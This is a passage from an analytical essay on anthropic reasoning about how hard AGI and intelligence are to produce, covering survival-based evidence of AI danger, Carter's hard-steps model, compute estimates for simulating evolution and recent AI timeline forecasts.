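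The more realistic case mixes mathematics with luck. Let a be the probability that some algorithm could run an AGI on a computer from the 1950s, and let b be the share of worlds that would find it within a few years if it exists. The average of h is then 1 − ab, so the likelihood ratio is

1 / (1 − ab)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the ratio is 1.02. If both are 0.5, it is 1.33. To get back to 5, ab has to be 0.8, so we would need to be at least 80 per cent sure that the algorithm exists and think that researchers in at least 80 per cent of worlds would find it quickly. The second claim is especially hard to believe, since thousands of researchers in our world have looked for better algorithms for decades without finding this one.

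*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* describes a case in which someone's survival would be evidence about mathematics. The person lives in a simulation and partly controls the computer that runs it. They make the computer pause the simulation, calculate the billionth digit of pi, and resume only if the digit is even. If they find that they still exist, they have evidence that the digit is even.

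The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose we start with even odds that AI is dangerous and the same 20 per cent chance that it is hard to build everywhere. Learning only that people are alive at year eighty raises the chance that AI is hard to build to 33 per cent, because it rules out a world where AI is both easy to build and deadly. But we can draw this conclusion only if we count survival as evidence, and doing so cancels the factor of five in favour of danger, as it did with a single world.

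Some people think that known theorems show AI to be hard. The writer Ramez Naam argued that designing a mind might take effort proportional to the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then design a mind only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that results about difficult problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas a good approximation is often enough. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a hard problem, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

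The essay also quotes Aaronson on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. If true, it limits brains as well as computers. Brains produce general intelligence anyway, so the conjecture can't explain why AGI didn't arrive in 1960.

### Is AI still hard in December 2026?

AI is now advancing quickly enough to raise doubts about the premise that it is hard to build. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the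 point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Other well-informed people are a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

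If these forecasts are right, AGI will arrive a little over eighty years after the first electronic computers. Building it still counts as hard, since nobody managed it within a few years, but an eighty-year wait gives no support to the idea that AGI is only just possible.

AI may have taken so long largely because it had to wait for faster hardware. Before about 2013, no computer could match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, and an AGI in 2027 would come only fourteen years later. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A Commodore 64 would have needed about 127 billion years to perform that many, nine times the age of the universe. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the progress since 2020 to this growth.

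McCandlish says that much of the recent progress also came from better algorithms rather than more computing. This makes the argument for danger slightly more plausible, because people in another world might have had the same ideas earlier. But the improvements seem to have come gradually. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before its later training, has fallen over time. OpenAI's has fallen too. People in another world would probably have needed many good ideas, rather than one lucky discovery, to build AGI early.

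Researchers could test this by using today's best methods to train models with no more computing power than a laboratory had in 1960, 1980 or 2000. If the models were still weak, then hardware was the main obstacle, and nearly all worlds with our physics would have had to wait for it to improve. If a model trained with the computing power of 1980 were surprisingly capable, that would be some evidence that AGI could have come much earlier, and a reason to lower h.

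## What evolution shows about how hard intelligence is

Evolution produced general intelligence in humans, and some people take this as a sign that AGI cannot be extremely hard to build. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so it may look easier to evolve than it is. This selection effect works in the opposite direction from the one in the argument that AI is dangerous. If AGI is deadly, nobody would be alive today in a world where it was easy to build, so AI looks harder to survivors than it usually is.

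*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) traces the argument to Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. In Chalmers's version, evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, so we can probably produce it too before long. Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before humans managed it.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. This could mean that building AI can't be very hard, since engineers can plan ahead. It could also mean that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer with genetic algorithms, which make random changes to programs and keep the ones that do best. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve on Earth.

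### The planets where nobody evolved

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. There may be a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life also develop intelligence. Or evolving intelligence may take so much luck that it happens on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. In both cases, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

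Sonar is different, because we could have existed without it. Suppose we think it equally likely that 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with civilizations also have animals that use sonar. Finding bats on Earth then makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. In the slides on evolution and AI, Shulman warns that a naive engineer might see that both sonar and intelligence evolved here and suppose they were about equally difficult.

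Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members see that intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Under SIA, the ratio is 10<sup>1000</sup> in favour of easy evolution, because there would be that many times more planets with people like us if intelligence evolved easily. Even if other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false.

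However, SIA counts only people who see what we see, and we see a planet where intelligence took billions of years to evolve and a sky with no sign of aliens. If intelligence always arose quickly, few civilizations would appear as late as ours did, and an older one might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve. So SIA may favour the view that intelligence evolves fairly often but usually takes a few billion years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the argument for AI, though some people will be suspicious of how little their reasoning depends on the evidence. Anyone who prefers SSA has to look more closely at what happened on Earth.

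The disagreement is again about whether to count our own existence as evidence, but one argument for counting it doesn't apply here. An engineer in 1945 could predict what her descendants would find, but nobody was on Earth four billion years ago to predict whether intelligence would evolve. By Sober's later test, we may treat humanity's survival since 1945 as evidence, but not its evolution. Someone can therefore reject the 5-to-1 result about danger and still think that our evolution isn't evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

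### The cost of rerunning evolution

If intelligence was not very hard to evolve, engineers might be able to evolve it again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how much computing power this would take:

1. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10<sup>5</sup>, insects have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons between them. This is on the high side, because most small insects may have only a few thousand each.
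2. Allowing ten times as many for all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup>.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that treat many neurons together might need only a thousandth as much as the simple one.
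4. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To rerun a billion years in one year, the computer has to work a billion times faster than life did.

They put the requirement at between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. The inputs listed here give a minimum of 10<sup>34</sup>, so their minimum looks about a thousand times too low. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would multiply their power by only 10<sup>15</sup>. The largest AI data centre of 2026 performs about 10<sup>21</sup>, about a ten-billionth of their minimum.

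Engineers simulating evolution would not have to copy its inefficiencies. Natural selection rarely favours intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding these inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which. Simulating the animals' surroundings would require more computation, though a simple artificial world might work better than a realistic one. They doubt that the reduction would be enough to make simulating evolution feasible.

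AI companies train a network by calculating which small changes would reduce its errors, instead of waiting for a helpful random mutation. The estimate is therefore a reason to doubt one way of building AGI, but we can infer little from it about the others.

### Clever animals on separate branches

Our existence guarantees that every step on the way to humans happened at least once, but not that any step happened twice or in animals that are not our ancestors. So when separate lineages develop the same ability independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, we can't easily explain the repetition by the fact that we could only observe a history that produced us.

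The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our lineage separated from that of elephants about 100 million years ago, and from that of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the abilities of such animals make it seem less likely that evolving complex learning and tool use from a worm's nervous system requires extraordinary luck.

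But the lucky step could have come earlier. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Perhaps its nervous system was likewise unusually easy to extend, and perhaps on most planets the first nervous system to evolve never leads to intelligence.

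Evolution could have needed another lucky step to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence. A crow's brain might work in a way that cannot grow into a human-level mind, just as a chess program cannot grow into a scientist. The fact that no other species has reached our level is weaker evidence for such a step than it seems, because the first species to get this far may usually prevent a second from following. Humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and helped cause many extinctions.

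Clever animals are therefore good evidence about how hard the middle stages of evolving intelligence were, but poor evidence about the first and last stages. An unlikely early step matters less for AI because, as Shulman points out, engineers already have computers, do not need to design multicellular life, and can dissect the nervous systems of simple animals. An unlikely step near the end would be a bigger problem, and it might also mean that chimpanzee-level AI gives little warning of human-level AI.

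### Picking locks against the clock

The dates of evolutionary events are evidence of how many lucky steps there were. In 1983 Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took roughly as long to evolve as the Sun will keep the Earth habitable in total. There is no obvious reason for these times to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so only a few lucky planets produce it in time, often near the end of their habitable period.

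Robin Hanson explained what happens on those planets with an analogy. Each person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who succeed. In a typical success, the two easiest locks open quickly, while the other three each take around a quarter or a third of an hour. A lock that would normally take a million years would also take about that long in a successful attempt, because anyone who needed more than an hour failed.

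Carter's model treats the difficult parts of evolution as locks of this kind. A hard step is one that would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable time, T. The steps have to happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening at any moment. Among planets that complete all n steps, the share that have finished by time t is

(t / T)<sup>n</sup>

The average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), so the average time left is T/(n + 1). The number of hard steps is therefore roughly the time used divided by the time left.

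According to *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), water was flowing on Earth 4.4 billion years ago. If intelligence took 4.4 billion years from then, the estimate depends on how much longer complex life can last:

| Habitable time left | Estimated hard steps | Chance of finishing this early with seven hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 billion years (the Sun's full lifetime, as Carter assumed in 1983) | 0.8 | 0.3% |
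| 1 billion years | 4.4 | 24% |
| 1.86 billion years | 2.4 | 8% |

Carter first proposed one or two hard steps. The estimates rose when climate models showed that the brightening Sun would end complex life much sooner than previously thought, and Carter titled a later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The estimates may now have to come back down. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) finds that land plants very probably have more than a billion years left and could plausibly have 1.86 billion.

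Current estimates give Earth another 1 billion or 1.86 billion habitable years. Neither estimate rules out seven hard steps with much confidence, but both rule out hundreds. If a billion years remain, a planet with a hundred hard steps would have only about a one in 800 million chance of completing them as early as Earth did. So luck cannot have been speeding up our evolution continuously for billions of years.

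Hard steps also tend to be evenly spaced in the model, so it is unlikely that several happened recently. If there were five, the chance that the last two fell within six million years of each other is about 0.5 per cent. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six million years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has been at most one hard step since then.

But counting the steps doesn't show how hard each one was. A step with a one in 10<sup>1000</sup> chance of happening would fit the dates as well as a step with a one in ten chance.

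### How rare, and were there hard steps at all?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) also try to estimate how difficult the steps were. They start by assuming almost nothing about how long each transition would take on average. They allow anything from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years, and give every power of ten equal weight. They then compare these waiting times with the dates in the fossil record, and correct for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which every transition happened before the Earth became uninhabitable.

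One version has three transitions: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells, and intelligence. Without the dates of these transitions, there is a 27 per cent probability that a planet like ours has a better than 1 in 100 chance of completing all three. Including the dates lowers that probability to 0.2 per cent. The dates count strongly against very short waiting times but hardly at all against very long ones.

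The result therefore depends on the maximum average wait they assume at the start. If they had capped the average wait for each transition at about 40 billion years, they would have found a 10 per cent probability that such a planet has a better than 1 in 10 chance. They consider a cap that low unreasonable. They acknowledge that the conclusion reverses under SIA, because their correction removes the evidence that SIA would use. Evidence that a transition happened twice would be more decisive, since it would rule out extremely long waits without relying on a counting rule.

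Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Carter could not think of a reason why evolution should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues suggest that complex cells, animals and humans could not appear until the environment suited them, which took billions of years. Oxygen, for example, has been plentiful enough for humans only for the last 800 million years or so.

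Candidates for hard steps usually seem to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer explanations other than difficulty. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may have taken all the available food and space, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could repeat it. Other lineages may also have made the same breakthrough and left no trace. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If a similar group had died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably not know that the step had happened twice.

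They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen, and still found a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence is below one in a trillion. That result also depends on their starting assumptions, because the transitions came quickly after the oxygen arrived, as we would expect if they were easy.

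Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. Bacteria that released oxygen evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells took more than a billion years to transform the planet. If such delays total D, the average time of the last step becomes

(nT + D) / (n + 1)

If the Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and there are no delays, its history best fits four hard steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, it best fits two or three, one of which is the appearance of humans.

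Astronomers may be able to test whether the evolution of oxygen-releasing bacteria was an extremely unlikely step. If it was, oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be very rare. If there were no hard steps, planets that develop life and stay habitable long enough should usually have such atmospheres. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it. Finding many planets with both gases would show that this step was easy, but human-level intelligence could still be rare.

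### Does luck undermine Cotra's estimate?

Cotra's forecast used evolution for its most cautious guess about the computation AGI would need. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain the calculation. The first neurons appeared about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ago, about 10<sup>21</sup> animals have been alive at any time, and the average one performed about 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second, like a nematode worm. The total is

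10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> operations

Cotra gave this guess a weight of 10 per cent and treated it as a rough upper limit. It lies within Shulman and Bostrom's range, which comes to about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations over their year of computing.

Ege Erdil asked whether selection makes the limit too low. Perhaps evolution runs on a vast number of planets and seldom produces intelligence. Then 10<sup>41</sup> operations is what evolution used on one of the rare successful planets, and engineers could use as many and get nothing. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, repeating the process until it worked would take about 10<sup>47</sup> operations. Ahuja and Schmidt put the correction at up to six powers of ten, which also raises the limit to as much as 10<sup>47</sup>. Their review is an unpolished draft,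 and selection alone could require a much larger correction, such as a thousand powers of ten if only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces intelligence.

The correction for AI is probably smaller. Engineers who learn from failed attempts should need far fewer than a million complete reruns. They already have computers, so they don't need to repeat any luck involved in the origin of life or of complex cells. The last stage, from apes to humans, also seems to have been too quick to be a hard step. If a hard step could start only once there were apes, and the Earth then had a billion years left, it would have been about equally likely to happen at any time in that billion years. The chance of it happening within the first six million would be 0.6 per cent. However, neurons themselves, or the way early brains used them, could still have been a stroke of luck that engineers would have to reproduce.

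The correction matters less now than it did when Cotra made the forecast. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and even the uncorrected limit is 200 trillion times higher. Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years don't expect it to need nearly that much computation, so raising the limit gives them little reason to change their dates.

### Hard to evolve and hard to build

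Different things are difficult for evolution and for engineers. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that were relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern civilizations. Evolution has huge populations and a great deal of time, but it works by small changes that are useful immediately, whereas engineers have theories and can aim at a distant goal. Other things are harder for engineers. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, yet people took more than a century to get from Cayley's sketch of an aeroplane to the Wright brothers.

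How long we took to build AI is much better evidence of how hard intelligence is to engineer than anything in the fossil record. Engineers might build intelligence within a century of their first computers even if it evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. They might also need eighty years of improvements in chips even if it evolves on most planets.

Evolution provides some evidence that AGI could not have run on a computer from the 1950s. The fastest of those machines performed a few tens of thousands of operations a second, which is close to Cotra's figure for a nematode. Brains use a lot of energy, so an animal that could think like a human with a worm's nervous system would have had a large advantage. As far as anyone knows, no such animal has evolved. The evidence is weak because evolution may have had no gradual path to such a mind. But it makes an early AGI somewhat less likely,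 which brings h closer to 1 and weakens the argument for danger even for people who accept its rules.

How hard it is for intelligence to evolve is a separate question from whether AGI would kill anyone. Intelligent species could be common in the universe and always build machines that destroy them, or exist only on Earth and build harmless ones. Unless we have some other reason to connect the two questions, intelligence is as likely to be hard to evolve if AGI is dangerous as if it is safe, so learning how hard it is wouldn't change the odds of danger. But if intelligence almost never evolves, the Great Filter is probably behind us, and we lose one reason to expect a catastrophe of any kind.
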